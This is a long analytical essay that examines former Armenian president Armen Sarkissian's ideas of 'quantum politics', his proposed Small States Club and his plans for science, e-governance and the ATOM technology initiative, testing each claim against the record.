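# Armen Sarkissian's proposals for governing in an age of fast technology

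## Why does Sarkissian think governments are falling behind technology?

Armen Sarkissian (born 1953) is an Armenian theoretical physicist who served as president of Armenia from April 2018 to February 2022. He taught physics at Yerevan State University from 1976 to 1984 and later headed its department for the computer modelling of complex systems, according to the biography in Armenpress' *Armen Sargsyan appointed Armenian Ambassador to UK*. In 1991 he co-created Wordtris, a word-game offshoot of Tetris, and opened newly independent Armenia's embassy in London. In AGBU's *Duty and Destiny*, he described himself at the time as "a zero diplomat with zero experience in politics". He became prime minister in November 1996 and resigned the following March after a cancer diagnosis. He then went back to diplomacy and business until the outgoing president offered him the presidency in January 2018.

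Sarkissian argues that technology, especially the internet, has changed how political events start and spread, while governments still run on older assumptions. He calls the older world of parties, parliaments and international bodies "classical politics" and compares it to Newton's predictable mechanics. He calls the newer condition "quantum politics", in which change is fast, hard to predict and often begins with individuals. His remedies include a club of small, technologically capable states, more science inside government and closer international cooperation.

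### A president without powers

Sarkissian had little chance to try remedies in office. Parliament elected him president, with the support of 90 of its 105 members, just as Armenia was completing its move to a parliamentary system in which the prime minister governs and the president's role is largely ceremonial. By June 2018 he was proposing constitutional changes to balance the powers of the two offices. When war with Azerbaijan broke out over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, he had no role in running it or in the negotiations that followed. Afterwards he called for the prime minister to resign and for an interim government to oversee early elections.

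Sarkissian resigned as Armenia's president in January 2022. He said that the president could not influence questions of war and peace or veto bills he thought harmful. The world had become "a zone of constant turbulence", he said, and he had no constitutional tools to help the country through it. Days later the Organised Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, alleged that he had held a St Kitts and Nevis passport, although Armenian law bars a president from dual citizenship. He denied that the matter was connected to his resignation and said that he had renounced his right to that citizenship.

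Sarkissian's resignation is poor evidence that governments are falling behind technology. The turbulence he describes in his statement sounds like quantum politics, but his complaint is a familiar one about how a constitution divides power between two offices. A stronger presidency would have resolved it regardless of technology.

### From the smartphone to the state

Sarkissian gave his fullest explanation of why governments are falling behind in a speech at the University of Bologna on 9 October 2021, which the office of the President of Armenia published as *We are at a turning point in our history* (2021). He argued that the internet and smart devices have connected people so closely that news and rumour cross the world at once. This gives a single person the reach that once required an organisation. In *We need an era of quantum politics*, an essay for the *Financial Times*, Sarkissian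 (2020) compared the individual to a particle that is "immensely powerful now via the world wide web". If anyone can set something off, small local events can have disproportionately large effects far away.

Sarkissian thinks institutions still keep to their old timetable. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2020, he said that voters in elections give a government a "green light for four or five years", while democracy now goes on "every day, every hour". In Bologna, he said that technology evolves "far beyond any regulation or any state oversight".

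That last claim matters most for governing technology, but he usually asserts it without naming a law that came too late or a regulator that failed. His closest example is in the Munich talk, which the office of the President of Armenia summarised in *President Armen Sarkissian spoke as a keynote speaker at the discussions* (2020). He said the Armenian government received thousands of online comments about taxes, most of them from fake users. Some of the real ones came from Armenians in California, who pay their taxes in the United States and would not be affected by an Armenian tax law. A minister reading those comments cannot easily tell who the constituents are, because the borders that settle that question for a tax office do not exist online.

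This is a good example, but it has little to do with speed. The ministry struggles partly because its authority stops at the border and partly because it cannot tell real opinion from fake. A government may also legislate too slowly, which is what "faster than states can manage" first suggests. Sarkissian does not distinguish between these problems, though they need different remedies. The first calls for agreements with other countries, the second for better technical knowledge, and the third for quicker rule-making.

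Sarkissian's favourite example is the Armenian revolution of 2018, which began within days of his inauguration. After two terms as president, Serzh Sargsyan became prime minister despite having promised to step down, and protests forced him out within a week. "The only thing you needed was a smartphone with Facebook," Sarkissian told the finance magazine CFI.co for its 2019 profile, *President Armen Sarkissian*. Someone sent out word and strangers closed a street, without a hierarchy giving orders. Armenians abroad, who he says number about ten million, followed events and joined in from a distance.

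The same profile also contains much that fits classical politics. The protests had a leader, Nikol Pashinyan, a journalist turned politician who walked for two weeks from Armenia's second city to the capital, led the crowds there and was arrested. His movement worked through parliament and the existing constitution. After Sargsyan fell, more protest and bargaining followed before parliament elected Pashinyan prime minister on 8 May, by 59 votes to 42. Facebook helps to explain how the streets filled so quickly, but the transfer of power went through the institutions that Sarkissian describes as losing relevance.

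Sarkissian's second example was Covid-19. In Munich, when the outbreak was still centred on China, he said the world was lucky that the virus had an incubation period of only 14 days; with a month or two, "the result would be totally quantum". The word "quantum" isn't needed to make the point, since a longer incubation period lets more infected people travel before anyone notices. He cited Europe's impulse to shut out Chinese travellers as an example of classical thinking. Later, in Bologna, he went further and called the pandemic a consequence of the changed world, saying that the same disease would never have had the same scale thirty or forty years earlier.

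Air travel surely sped up the virus's spread. Sarkissian's claim about scale is weaker, because the 1918 influenza travelled the world on ships and troop trains and killed tens of millions. His own response was classical too, consisting of sensible precautions that a health officer in 1918 would have recognised. His *Financial Times* essay says that from February 2020 the presidential palace put one employee in each office and held meetings outdoors. The Chinese ambassador was also asked to keep his distance, which caused a public outcry.

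### How the idea developed

Sarkissian said in Bologna that he began speaking of quantum politics in the early 2000s, at the World Economic Forum and elsewhere. The public record is clearer from 2018, when the *Financial Times* interviewed him about it. According to Panorama.am's summary, *The Financial Times discusses the essence of “quantum politics” with Armenia’s president*, the piece gave another example in Donald Trump, who bypassed formal institutions and presented his own version of reality to 54.7 million Twitter followers. The Munich talk and the *Financial Times* essay followed in 2020. That year Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, and Thierry Malleret also used the term in their book on the pandemic, according to Armenpress' *Armenian president's brainchild theory addressed in “first policy book”*.

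Others also borrowed from physics. Scholars at the University of Sydney had held two symposiums on quantum ideas and international relations by the time the World Economic Forum published *When quantum mechanics and international relations collide* in 2015.

Sarkissian has kept to the theme since leaving office. "It is not classical anymore. It is quantum," he says of the world in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Former Armenian President Armen Sarkissian says nations must adapt*. The broadcaster gives no date for the interview, but it took place around his visit to a health and longevity conference at the University of California, Los Angeles. UCLA Global's *A global conversation on the future of healthcare* (2026) dates that event to late February 2026, so the interview is probably from that month or soon after. He also says that international institutions have lost much of their authority and that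 countries should adjust "instead of pretending the old system will save us". His emphasis has shifted from the person in the street with a phone, who was the main actor in 2018, to the state that masters technology faster than its rivals.

In September 2026, Sarkissian attended a meeting on AI that King Charles, a personal friend, held with technology executives and officials, the Armenian newspaper Aravot reported in *ՀՀ 4-րդ նախագահը ՄԹ թագավորի հրավերով մասնակցել է ԱԲ զարգացմանը նվիրված քննարկման* (2026). At the meeting, at Dumfries House in Scotland, the king urged leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia to keep the technology under control, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026).

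### Is any of it quantum?

Sarkissian has explained what he means by "quantum" in several ways. In a talk in Munich, he said he used the term in its "figurative meaning", then said he believed quantum mechanics could explain human society too, since it explains atoms and molecules. In Bologna, he wanted "quantum" read "both as a metaphor and as an actual change". He told CFI.co that he could not apply quantum mechanics directly to society and meant "a method of thinking and logic", or a mathematical method for predicting what a society might do.

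The "actual change" is real in one respect. Smartphones and computers depend on quantum physics, and quantum computers and communication systems will use it more directly. But using these devices does not make people behave like quantum particles. The Synergia Foundation's *Quantum Cognition in Modern Politics*, which is sympathetic to Sarkissian, also raises the question of how far quantum concepts apply outside physics. It finds that they influence international relations most concretely through the race to build quantum technology.

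Randomness and connection are not enough to make a system quantum. What sets quantum mechanics apart is how it calculates chances. Suppose that a particle can reach a detector by two routes. Physicists assign each route a number called an amplitude, add the two amplitudes, and only then square the result to get the probability. In the simplest case, with amplitudes *a* and *b*:

(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*

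Ordinary probability would give only *a*² + *b*², the chance of one route plus the chance of the other. The extra term, 2*ab*, is interference. It can be negative, so opening a second route can make the particle less likely to arrive. A quantum theory of society would need something in political life that behaves this way, and nothing in Sarkissian's account of the revolution or the virus does.

Ordinary network effects explain both quite well. A message or infection that each person passes on to 0.9 others on average dies out after reaching about ten people in all. If the average is 1.1 and it survives the first few rounds, it can grow until it runs out of new people to reach. By the hundredth round, the expected number of new recipients is nearly 14,000. A difference too small for any ministry to measure at the start can therefore determine whether an upheaval follows. Faster communication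 shortens each round. Classical arithmetic thus accounts for the speed, the powerful individuals and the large distant effects. Sarkissian came close to saying so in Munich when he described the revolution as a "chain reaction", which is this type of process.

Sarkissian also borrows the idea that observation changes what is observed. His evidence, in the CFI.co profile, is that Facebook and Google show each user a different selection of news. That is true and politically important, but it happens because software sorts stories by user. People who read different accounts of a protest don't change that protest by reading about it, though what they do afterwards may well affect the next one.

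Jim Al-Khalili of the University of Surrey, the only physicist the *Financial Times* consulted, was sceptical of the parallels with quantum theory but agreed with Sarkissian that the world's growing complexity makes it harder to manage, Panorama.am reports. Schwab and Malleret also write about complexity and how it limits knowledge. Complex systems were Sarkissian's own field in Yerevan, and his diagnosis loses little when restated in terms of complexity rather than quantum theory.

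Sarkissian's "method of thinking" is most useful as advice to expect surprises and to reason in probabilities instead of fixed plans. He claims more for it in the 2020 essay, saying that people who see the world as quantum will understand why things happen and can forecast them "with some degree of probability". But he doesn't attach a probability to any future event in the essay or in his Munich and Bologna talks, so there is no way to check whether the method predicts better than ordinary judgement.

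### A diagnosis without an institution

Sarkissian's diagnosis, even if correct, may not show what a government should build. According to a CFI.co profile, he admits that quantum politics still lacks a management framework, but does not necessarily see this as a problem because the idea is about the energy of individuals. He also thinks governments should stop planning, according to the profile, since as a Soviet professor he could not have imagined the collapse of the Soviet Union. Yet in the same interview he asks for "a plan to attain our goals, starting with tax law", and wants businesses to know what legal system and tax code Armenia will have in five or ten years. These views may be compatible if he means that governments should keep the rules steady and give up forecasting events, but he does not spell that out.

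When asked in Munich what to do about the online world, Sarkissian said that someone must first work out how to regulate it, because no one can apply rules that do not yet exist. "I have got some ideas but will not present them now," he said, since they might seem ridiculous even to politicians. He made only one specific proposal, a climate scheme under which Armenia could plant trees instead of repaying some of its foreign debt. Countries have traded debt for conservation since the 1980s, through ordinary contracts between governments, creditors and charities, but he presented the idea as unconventional and expected international lenders to object.

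Sarkissian's preference for small states, the subject of his 2023 book *The Small States Club*, needs arguments beyond his diagnosis of why governments are falling behind technology. A reader could accept the whole diagnosis and still want a powerful global regulator, a nimble national agency, or less regulation.

The fuller framework was supposed to appear in another book, *A Quantum World*, which Sarkissian was writing with his son Hayk in August 2020. Hayk had spent the London lockdown turning years of their conversations into chapters, and the book was meant to help people "navigate the future". In Bologna in October 2021, Sarkissian said that they had just finished it and presented the preface as his speech. It appears never to have come out. HowTheLightGetsIn's *The Theory of Quantum Politics w/ Armen Sarkissian* (2024), which announced his talk at the festival in Hay-on-Wye that May,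 advertised his "new theory" of quantum politics but described him as the author of *The Small States Club*. That was also the only one of his books that FOX 11 Los Angeles mentioned in 2026.

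## What is the Small States Club, and could it work?

The Small States Club is the new institution that Sarkissian has described most fully. It would bring together about twenty small, successful countries to compare experience, act jointly and help settle conflicts. He also calls it the S20, after the G20 forum of the world's largest economies. In his 2023 book, he counts a country as small if it has 15 million people or fewer, according to Sam Thorne's *Book Review* for the BEARR Trust, a British charity that works in the former Soviet region. The book presents nine countries as models: Singapore, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Israel, Estonia, Switzerland, Ireland, Botswana and Jordan. A tenth chapter describes Armenia as a country that wasted its chances.

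Sarkissian has not settled what kind of body the club would be. At an industrial summit in September 2020, he called it "neither an alliance, nor an international organization", but a venue where small states would present what they had done right or wrong, as 1lurer.am reported in *The road toward the future should be based on our success* (2020). In May 2025, in UCLA's *The 2024-25 Bernard Brodie Distinguished Lecture on the Conditions of Peace*, he asked small smart states to create "a new organization, S20", but later in the event he said it should not be an organization.

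Sarkissian has given the club bigger jobs over time. A venue for swapping experience needs little formal organization, but in *The power of small and smart states*, an article for the Saudi newspaper Arab News, he wants members to arbitrate conflicts and temper the aggression of large powers. Arbitration needs rules about who speaks for the club and what happens when a member is a party to the dispute. He also expects the club to produce joint initiatives and new growth strategies for small states, but he has not named a policy that its members would adopt together.

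He argues that small states suit this work because war can end them. He writes in Arab News that the great and middle powers extinguished hundreds of the 400 small states that existed in 1648. He also thinks that small states are more inventive than large ones, and cites the Bloomberg Innovation Index, where they hold eight of the top ten places. (By December 2025 he was claiming all ten places in "the innovation index".) But ten countries chosen at random would also include about eight small ones, since about 150 states are small by Sarkissian's own figure and the United Nations has 193 members.

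### Smart power

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, distinguished hard power, which works by coercion, from soft power, which works by attraction. From the early 2000s he used "smart power" for strategies that combine the two, and Hillary Clinton made it a theme of American foreign policy in 2009. Sarkissian uses the term for the same combination, strengthened by intelligent use of technology, including AI. The emphasis on technology is his own contribution, but he told his UCLA audience that he had introduced the term itself, and that Nye had jokingly called it a "Sarkissian Boson" that holds hard and soft power together.

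Sarkissian sees AI as a source of national strength. He praises the UAE for opening a university of artificial intelligence in Abu Dhabi, and he thinks AI will let small countries fight. He said at UCLA that a small state can afford a million drones and therefore have "a huge army". Speaking to FOX 11 Los Angeles, he again compared a million soldiers to a million AI-run drones.

Large states can buy drones too, and more of them, and Russia and Ukraine each build them by the million. Cheap drones may change the balance between two small states more than the balance between a small state and a large one. In 2020, for example, Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian tanks and artillery in Nagorno-Karabakh. Such a shift would weaken the case for the club. If small countries prefer peace because they cannot afford war, a weapon that makes war cheaper gives them less reason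 to prefer it.

### From "soon" to the S20

Sarkissian told an interviewer that he had publicly called for the club five months earlier, on a visit to Israel in January 2020. Little from that month confirms this, so the date rests on his later account. His office's *Small countries too, can be strong, efficient and successful* (2020) reports that he met Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, in Abu Dhabi on 13 January, and that they agreed their countries had much in common as small but strong states. Eight days later, Armenpress' *My small Christian country and UAE can spread tolerance across globe* quoted him calling for dialogue among successful smaller nations. His office's long account of the Israeli trip, *Working visit of the President Armen Sarkissian to the State of Israel* (2020), covers his meetings with Israel's president and its innovation authority and reproduces a lecture at length,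 but does not mention the club.

That interviewer was John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, writing for the startup news site Sifted. In his *Startups can re-invent the post-pandemic world, says Armenian president* (2020), Sarkissian said he had discussed the club with several leaders, including Qatar's emir, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Singapore's prime minister and the presidents of Montenegro and Rwanda. "I will be launching the Club officially soon," he said. In August his office reported in *President Armen Sarkissian spoke on the phone with the President of Singapore* (2020) that several heads of state had approved of the project and that Singapore's president, Halimah Yacob, had expressed "great interest". These are Armenian accounts of what other leaders thought. Singapore's presidency is also largely ceremonial, so Yacob's interest did not commit her government to the project.

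War with Azerbaijan broke out on 27 September 2020, and Sarkissian left office in early 2022 without launching the club. He took the idea up again in *The Small States Club* (2023), which Hurst published that December. The Arab News article, where he uses the name S20, is undated. He discusses the reaction to the book in it, and the article was online by January 2025, so it appeared between those two dates. In it he reports that representatives of "key small states" were enthusiastic, but names none of them. (Another group already uses the short name: the science academies of the G20 countries have met as Science20, or S20, since 2017.)

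Sarkissian promoted the club at the House of Lords in March 2025 and at UCLA in May. UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2025), reported that he wanted a G20-like forum of rising small states. That December, AGBU described him as still "at work on an initiative" to create the club. By early December 2026, almost six and a half years after he promised a launch "soon", there was no public sign of a founding meeting, a charter or a member.

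### What the reviewers found missing

Thorne's review is friendly to the book, which he calls "eminently readable", but he wants to know who could join the club, what members would gain and how it would run. He notes that Sarkissian recalls raising the idea with leaders without saying how they responded, and that Sarkissian doesn't judge the nine foreign countries by one standard. Thorne also thinks the book underplays geography and membership of bodies such as the European Union and NATO.

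Sarkissian wants small states to depend less on big powers, yet several of the countries he holds up as models are secure partly because a big power protects them. Estonia belongs to NATO, and Qatar hosts an American airbase, which he lists among its advantages.

Alfred Sant is a former prime minister of Malta. In Sant's *[Book Review] The small states club* (2024), he finds that neither "small" nor "success" is well defined, and that most UN members could fit within the range of countries in the book. He adds that today's success can turn into disaster within a decade or two. Ireland, one of Sarkissian's models, needed an international bailout in 2010. If the club admits countries because they are successful, it would need a rule for members that later fail.

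The Hungarian reviewer Péter Pál Kránitz is more sympathetic to the club, which he presents as the plan for an organisation that Sarkissian had tried to create as president. In *A kisállamok mentik meg a világot?* ("Will small states save the world?", 2024), he explains that the club would rely on its members' diplomatic skill and connections instead of geopolitical weight. Agreements among a few states could then become models for tackling global problems.

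Sarkissian describes the book as "not a scholarly book" but a collection of reflections, which is a fair reply to anyone who expected a controlled comparison of nine countries. It's a weaker reply to questions about the club, because the book is also a manifesto for creating it, and readers would expect a manifesto to include the membership rules. In Arab News, he also blames large states, saying they resist the idea because their pre-eminence depends on the status quo, but he doesn't name any of these states or describe anything they did. Large states could ignore the club or pressure its members, but they have no veto over a meeting of twenty small governments.

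### Do small states want the same peace?

The best argument for the club is that small states have strong reasons to keep the international system going. They trade heavily, they cannot match a great power militarily, and a rule against conquest protects them most. Danny Quah, an economist at the National University of Singapore, has argued that what matters now is who has the most reason to maintain the system, rather than who has the most power to do so.

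But a government can want that rule in general and still gain from breaking it against a weaker neighbour. Azerbaijan has about ten million people and Armenia about three million, so both are small by Sarkissian's definition, and they have fought two full-scale wars since the Soviet Union collapsed. Sarkissian said in a September 2020 talk that the club was not for or against anything. In the same talk, three weeks before the second war began, he accused Azerbaijan of starting military action on the border and of threatening Armenia's nuclear power station.

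Some of his preferred members have also clashed with each other. When he consulted the emir of Qatar and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, the UAE was taking part in a blockade of Qatar that lasted from 2017 to 2021. Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar's capital, in September 2025, while Qatar was mediating between Israel and Hamas. At UCLA Sarkissian named Rwanda as another possible member, "although controversially". UN experts have reported that Rwandan troops fought alongside rebels in eastern Congo.

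None of this makes small states worse than large ones. Most of the roughly 150 small states are not fighting anyone, and a club could choose twenty peaceful ones. But Sarkissian tends to list countries in dangerous regions, because he admires them for surviving there.

Kal Raustiala, the law professor who chaired the UCLA event, raised a related doubt, suggesting that small states may have prospered because the decades after 1945 were relatively peaceful, and that this peace may be ending. Sarkissian replied that pressure strengthens a small state as exercise strengthens a body, then turned to the failings of German energy policy. Exercise is a poor comparison for the danger Raustiala had in mind, that bigger neighbours might absorb small states altogether.

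Qatar's record supports part of Sarkissian's case, since it shows that a small, rich and well-connected country can mediate between enemies who will not meet. But Qatar does this without a club, and membership might hinder it. Both sides need to believe that a mediator favours neither, which is harder if only one of them belongs to the same club as the mediator.

Armenia and Azerbaijan turned to a large power, the United States. They initialled a peace treaty in Washington in August 2025, which Armenia called a historic milestone in a 2026 statement to the EBRD, a European development bank. Armenia also reported signing an agreement with the United States that May on a transport route. Both countries have been invited to the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Tert.am's *Armenia and Azerbaijan have been invited to the G20 Summit* (2026).

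### What "smart" would rule out

Sarkissian could reply that his club is for smart states, not for every small one. That condition does exclude some countries. He told the UCLA audience that Turkmenistan has as much gas as Qatar but is far less successful. But the condition might not exclude an aggressor. Kránitz identifies three requirements in the book: a strong shared identity and sense of vocation, a national mission with strong leadership, and a clearly expressed vision backed by strategic planning. Azerbaijan's government could claim to meet all three, and to have planned for the 2020 war better than Armenia did. Sarkissian said at UCLA that Armenia lost because "we were not smart".

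Democracy is not a criterion either. Sarkissian said that in studying Botswana he was "not interested in human rights in that state or democracy or not", because the states he considers successful are governed in such different ways. He also applies the size criterion loosely. He told the same audience that Saudi Arabia, which has more than 30 million people and already belongs to the G20, could be considered a small state because its political influence had been small for its potential.

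The remaining criterion for membership is success, and Sarkissian decides case by case which states have achieved it. He says Armenia has not, so by his own test the country whose president proposed the club could not yet join. He presumably hopes that it would learn enough from the members to join later.

A written rule could fix much of this. The club might require members to keep no troops on a neighbour's territory without its consent, or to take their disputes with one another to arbitration before offering to arbitrate for others. Either rule would make the promise of peace more believable, but would probably keep out some of the states Sarkissian most wants as members.

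### The forum that already exists

Small states have had their own club since 1992, when Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in New York. The informal group has 108 member countries. According to *Small States*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it meets several times a year and has chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London. By 2025 Singapore had brought 147 ambassadors from 85 countries on study visits.

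Singapore has also built smaller groups. In 2009 it set up the Global Governance Group, whose 30 small and medium-sized member countries press the G20 to listen to the rest of the UN and meet representatives of the G20's past, present and incoming presidencies each year. In 2023, 55 members of the forum formed the Small States Group to seek middle-ground positions in polarised negotiations over the UN's Pact for the Future. The group has since taken up UN reform. The Commonwealth has its own ministerial meeting on small states, planned for Antigua and Barbuda in November 2026, according to its *Key 2026 Events to Watch*.

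On AI, the forum has also done much of what Sarkissian wanted his club to do in general. In 2022 it added a digital branch, whose members asked for a collection of good practice. Singapore and Rwanda, two of the governments he had consulted about his club, compiled it and published it on 22 September 2024 as IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024). IMDA is Singapore's digital development agency and regulator. Estonia and Switzerland, which were on Sarkissian's list, are among the 24 other countries acknowledged in the playbook for contributions or support, but Armenia is not.

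It is more sober than his speeches. Members reported that they lacked money, data and AI specialists, and that their home markets were too small to provide economies of scale or give them much influence over how AI develops. Estonia is Sarkissian's leading example of digital government, but its economics ministry wrote that small states often lack high-performance computing and advanced research capacity. The ministry proposes sharing open-source tools across borders.

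The playbook describes what particular governments do about these shortages. Estonia, for example, trains a tenth of its public employees each year and wants 80 per cent of its people to have basic AI and data skills by 2030. Other chapters cover trust in AI and international partnerships. The playbook is not binding, and its compilers call it a "living document" that they aim to update as members learn more. The UN Development Programme has continued this kind of work with *Small States, Big Signals* (July 2026), a report based on workshops and meetings in eleven countries and territories about how they are adopting AI and handling its risks.

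An S20 could benefit from being smaller and more selective than the forum. Twenty governments have 190 pairs of relations to manage, while the forum's 108 have 5,778. If presidents and prime ministers attended, they could also settle matters that ambassadors cannot. But forum members can already form a smaller group when they need one, without first deciding which of them are successful, as the 55 countries of the Small States Group have shown. The S20 would also lack the G20's weight. The G20's members produce roughly 85 per cent of the world's output, so their agreements matter even when no other country signs.

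The modest version of the club that Sarkissian described in September 2020, where leaders compare successes and mistakes, could work, and any willing government could host it next year. Much of it would duplicate what Singapore already runs. Joint arbitration would be new, but Sarkissian has yet to explain how a club that includes rivals would arbitrate.

### Vaccines, science and AI

Sarkissian's clearest call for international scientific cooperation concerned Covid-19. In the June 2020 interview, he told Thornhill that the best way to develop a vaccine was open collaboration among governments and between governments and companies. He said governments had a responsibility to ensure this and to press private institutions to take part. He did not say what they should share or what should happen to a company that refused.

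In late May 2020 one small state, Costa Rica, and the World Health Organization launched a pool in which companies and laboratories could share patents, data and know-how for Covid-19 products. Dozens of countries supported it, but the main vaccine makers did not join. The episode suggests that small states can propose a good idea but may need someone with more leverage to make companies accept it.

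Sarkissian's scientific diplomacy in Israel was smaller and more concrete. He said he wanted to rebuild ties between Armenian and Israeli scientists. He recalled that Jewish students came to study in Armenia in the 1970s after Soviet universities turned them away. During the visit, his ATOM initiative, which aimed to bring AI research to Armenia, signed a memorandum on academic cooperation with the Holon Institute of Technology.

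Sarkissian has become more critical of the UN. In September 2020 he called it a "very valuable and powerful heritage" that countries should reinforce. By March 2025 he said it was no longer effective and proposed small states as the counterbalance to major powers, as Thorne reported in *Dr Armen Sarkissian talk* (2025).

Sarkissian proposes no international rule, treaty or agency for AI in his Arab News article, his UCLA lecture or his interviews with Thornhill and FOX 11, and none of the three reviewers of his book mentions one. His lecture in Holon was called "Geopolitical realities in the era of artificial intelligence", but he spent it on quantum politics, education and Armenia's hopes of becoming a harbour for data. The closest he came to a proposal on that trip was at the Technion, where he told students that people remained the most important actors in AI's development and that without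 love, respect and honesty the planet would become hell.

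## What would he change inside governments, and what part would scientists and AI play?

Most of Sarkissian's advice on running a government comes from his June 2020 interview with Thornhill, early in the pandemic. He wanted governments to follow scientific advice, move their work online, support startups and teach business together with science. Elsewhere he says they should use methods from the natural sciences to assess global risks. He gives no budget or deadline and proposes no new body to carry out these ideas. The only institution he mentions, Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, already existed.

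### The five remedies

Sarkissian told Thornhill that people were getting mixed messages about the virus from governments, friends and employers, and that only science could provide the right guidance. He concluded that countries could drop blanket lockdowns and protect the groups, industries and workers most at risk.

Scientists can settle only part of that. An epidemiologist can estimate how many older people would die if restaurants reopened, but the estimate doesn't determine how many deaths are worth accepting to keep restaurants in business. Sarkissian partly recognises this, since he also speaks of "an extremely fine line between public health and public well-being". He doesn't say who should draw the line, or whether a minister who rejects the scientists' advice should have to explain why.

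He also finds it harder to defer to experts in practice. At UCLA in 2025 he said he had his "own opinion about vaccination", because he had taken five doses and still spent ten days in hospital with Covid-19. Vaccine trials enrol tens of thousands of people because researchers can learn very little from one patient's experience.

In a January 2019 talk at Armenia's National Academy of Sciences, Sarkissian argued for borrowing scientific methods. Two hundred years ago, he said, a pandemic that began in China would have taken years to reach Europe, while today the second case might appear in Argentina or New York. Financial shocks travel just as fast. According to Armenpress' *‘Artificial Intelligence will be crucial’, President Sarkissian on global science*, he wanted to assess such risks with methods from physics, chemistry and biology, which he thinks adapt better. The pandemic was a good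 example to choose a year before Covid-19, though public health experts had worried about a similar outbreak since SARS in 2003.

Sarkissian never says which methods he means. Epidemiologists have modelled outbreaks with differential equations since the 1920s, and central banks use network models to study how one bank's failure would spread to others. He used to run a university department for modelling complex systems, so he could presumably say which models ministries lack. In 2020 he promised more in a "soon-to-be-released book", *Quantum Behaviour of Global Risks*. Five years later he told a UCLA audience to buy a forthcoming book for his full account of quantum politics.

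He says more about e-governance, which means running public services and government work through digital systems. He expects it to keep a government working through a crisis and to bring in people officials hadn't heard from. As evidence of resilience, he says a seventh of Singapore's government workforce was already working from home before the pandemic. That figure covers only remote work, so it doesn't show whether a citizen could register a birth or claim a benefit online.

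He hopes e-governance will make governments more representative, but in his own story about the tax consultation, most of the online comments came from fake users. An online consultation represents more people only if officials can check who is writing. Estonia, which he admires, can do this with a state-issued digital identity. He told Thornhill that Armenia was "taking decisive steps" towards e-governance but did not name one.

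Sarkissian also told the UCLA audience that the ten leading countries in new methods of government are all small, with Estonia first. He didn't name the ranking. The UN's 2024 survey of e-government put Denmark first and Estonia second, and its top ten included South Korea, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and Australia. Being small may help a country move its government online, but many larger countries have done it too.

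He wants tax incentives for startup investors, and laws and education that suit new companies. He expects many people to lose their jobs in a crisis and some to take the risk of starting a business, as happened after 2008. He thinks governments should help them instead of reviving "expiring industries". Tax incentives are at least a specific measure that governments can use, but he doesn't suggest a rate or say which investors should qualify.

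His education proposal, BASTEM, adds business administration to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and would teach them as one connected subject. He doesn't say at what age it would begin or which existing lessons it would replace. He told the Italian broadcaster RAI that changing education was "the first thing we need to do", according to Zartonk Media's *President Sarkissian Wants To Lead Armenia Into The New Digital Age*. He pointed to TUMO, a centre in Yerevan where teenagers learn technology and design after school, as a model for new teaching methods.

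### Advisers, ministers and conference guests

Sarkissian favors having scientists advise governments, hold office in them and meet their leaders at conferences, but his only detailed reform concerns holding office. Armenia's constitution requires ministers to hold only Armenian citizenship and to have lived in the country for the previous four years. At UCLA he complained that these rules shut out Noubar Afeyan, a co-founder of the vaccine company Moderna, and Ara Darzi, a surgeon who served as a health minister in Britain. He would change the constitution so that Armenians from abroad could serve.

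That specific legal change might well help a small country short of experts. The usual reason for barring dual citizens from ministerial office is that they may have divided loyalties in a dispute between their two countries. Sarkissian also has a personal interest in the change, since the allegation that followed his resignation concerned a second citizenship. His reform would open ministries to successful emigrants of every profession without reserving any post for a scientist.

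Afeyan and Darzi could help without becoming ministers, as Afeyan did when he co-founded the Foundation for Armenian Science and Technology in 2017. An advisory council could include both men without changing the constitution. But in his interview with Thornhill, his talks as president and his UCLA lecture, Sarkissian does not call for such a council, a chief scientific adviser or reserved posts. Britain has had a chief scientific adviser since 1964, and most of its departments now have their own. These advisers can see a policy before the minister decides on it.

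Sarkissian put more of his own effort into the Armenian Summit of Minds, a conference in the resort town of Dilijan. Thierry Malleret, who later wrote the pandemic book with Klaus Schwab, organised it. Public Radio of Armenia reported that Sarkissian, opening one of the summits, said half of it would deal with geopolitics and half with how AI, biotechnology and other new technologies were changing the world.

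Participants in the summit's closing session in June 2019 included a Google executive, a strategy director from the Italian defence company Leonardo, the chairman of the Armenian branch of the chip-design company Synopsys, a central bank researcher and a professor from the University of Kent. Sarkissian's office reported that he hoped the summit might become an "ark" that could save the world. He also said three questions remained after the discussions: "What is going on, what to do, and how to do?"

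A conference like this can introduce ministers to people they would otherwise never meet, but it cannot make ministers listen or give its guests the right to see a policy before the government announces it. The 2020 summit was to be about AI and geopolitics. Sarkissian moved it from May to October because of the pandemic, but by then Armenia was at war.

### What became of ATOM

ATOM, short for Advanced Tomorrow, is the best practical test of these ideas because Sarkissian started it himself. He wanted Armenia to become a partner of large technology companies, not just a buyer of their products, according to Armenpress' *President Sarkissian attends Silicon Mountains technology forum in Yerevan*. In December 2019 he said he expected IBM, Dassault Systèmes, Thales and others to help set up research centres and laboratories in Armenia.

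Two months later, he told Armenian IT companies that ATOM had three parts, apparently AI, mathematical modelling and education. He also said he had preliminary agreements with two dozen companies, according to Armenpress' *President Sarkissian meets with representatives of IT companies*.

By August 2020, sixteen foreign companies had expressed interest, according to the President of Armenia's *President Armen Sarkissian held a meeting on the process of implementation* (2020). This was fewer than the February figure, which may have included smaller firms. Some had signed memoranda of understanding and others had reached preliminary agreements. Siemens, Safran and Leonardo were now among the companies named, but the president's office did not report that any company had promised money, staff or a building. The plan had also grown, and ATOM was now to be a platform, a scientific centre, a "small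 town of the future" and an institute that would shape culture.

Sarkissian described the town to RAI as a city for AI research and development. It would host large companies from Italy, France and the United States, and later the best students. He also dreamed of an AI "Disneyland" where children would learn about science. The city does not seem to have progressed beyond these announcements, and no evidence of the joint laboratories has emerged. As a largely ceremonial president, Sarkissian had no ministry or budget to build them, and the pandemic and the war would have slowed any such project.

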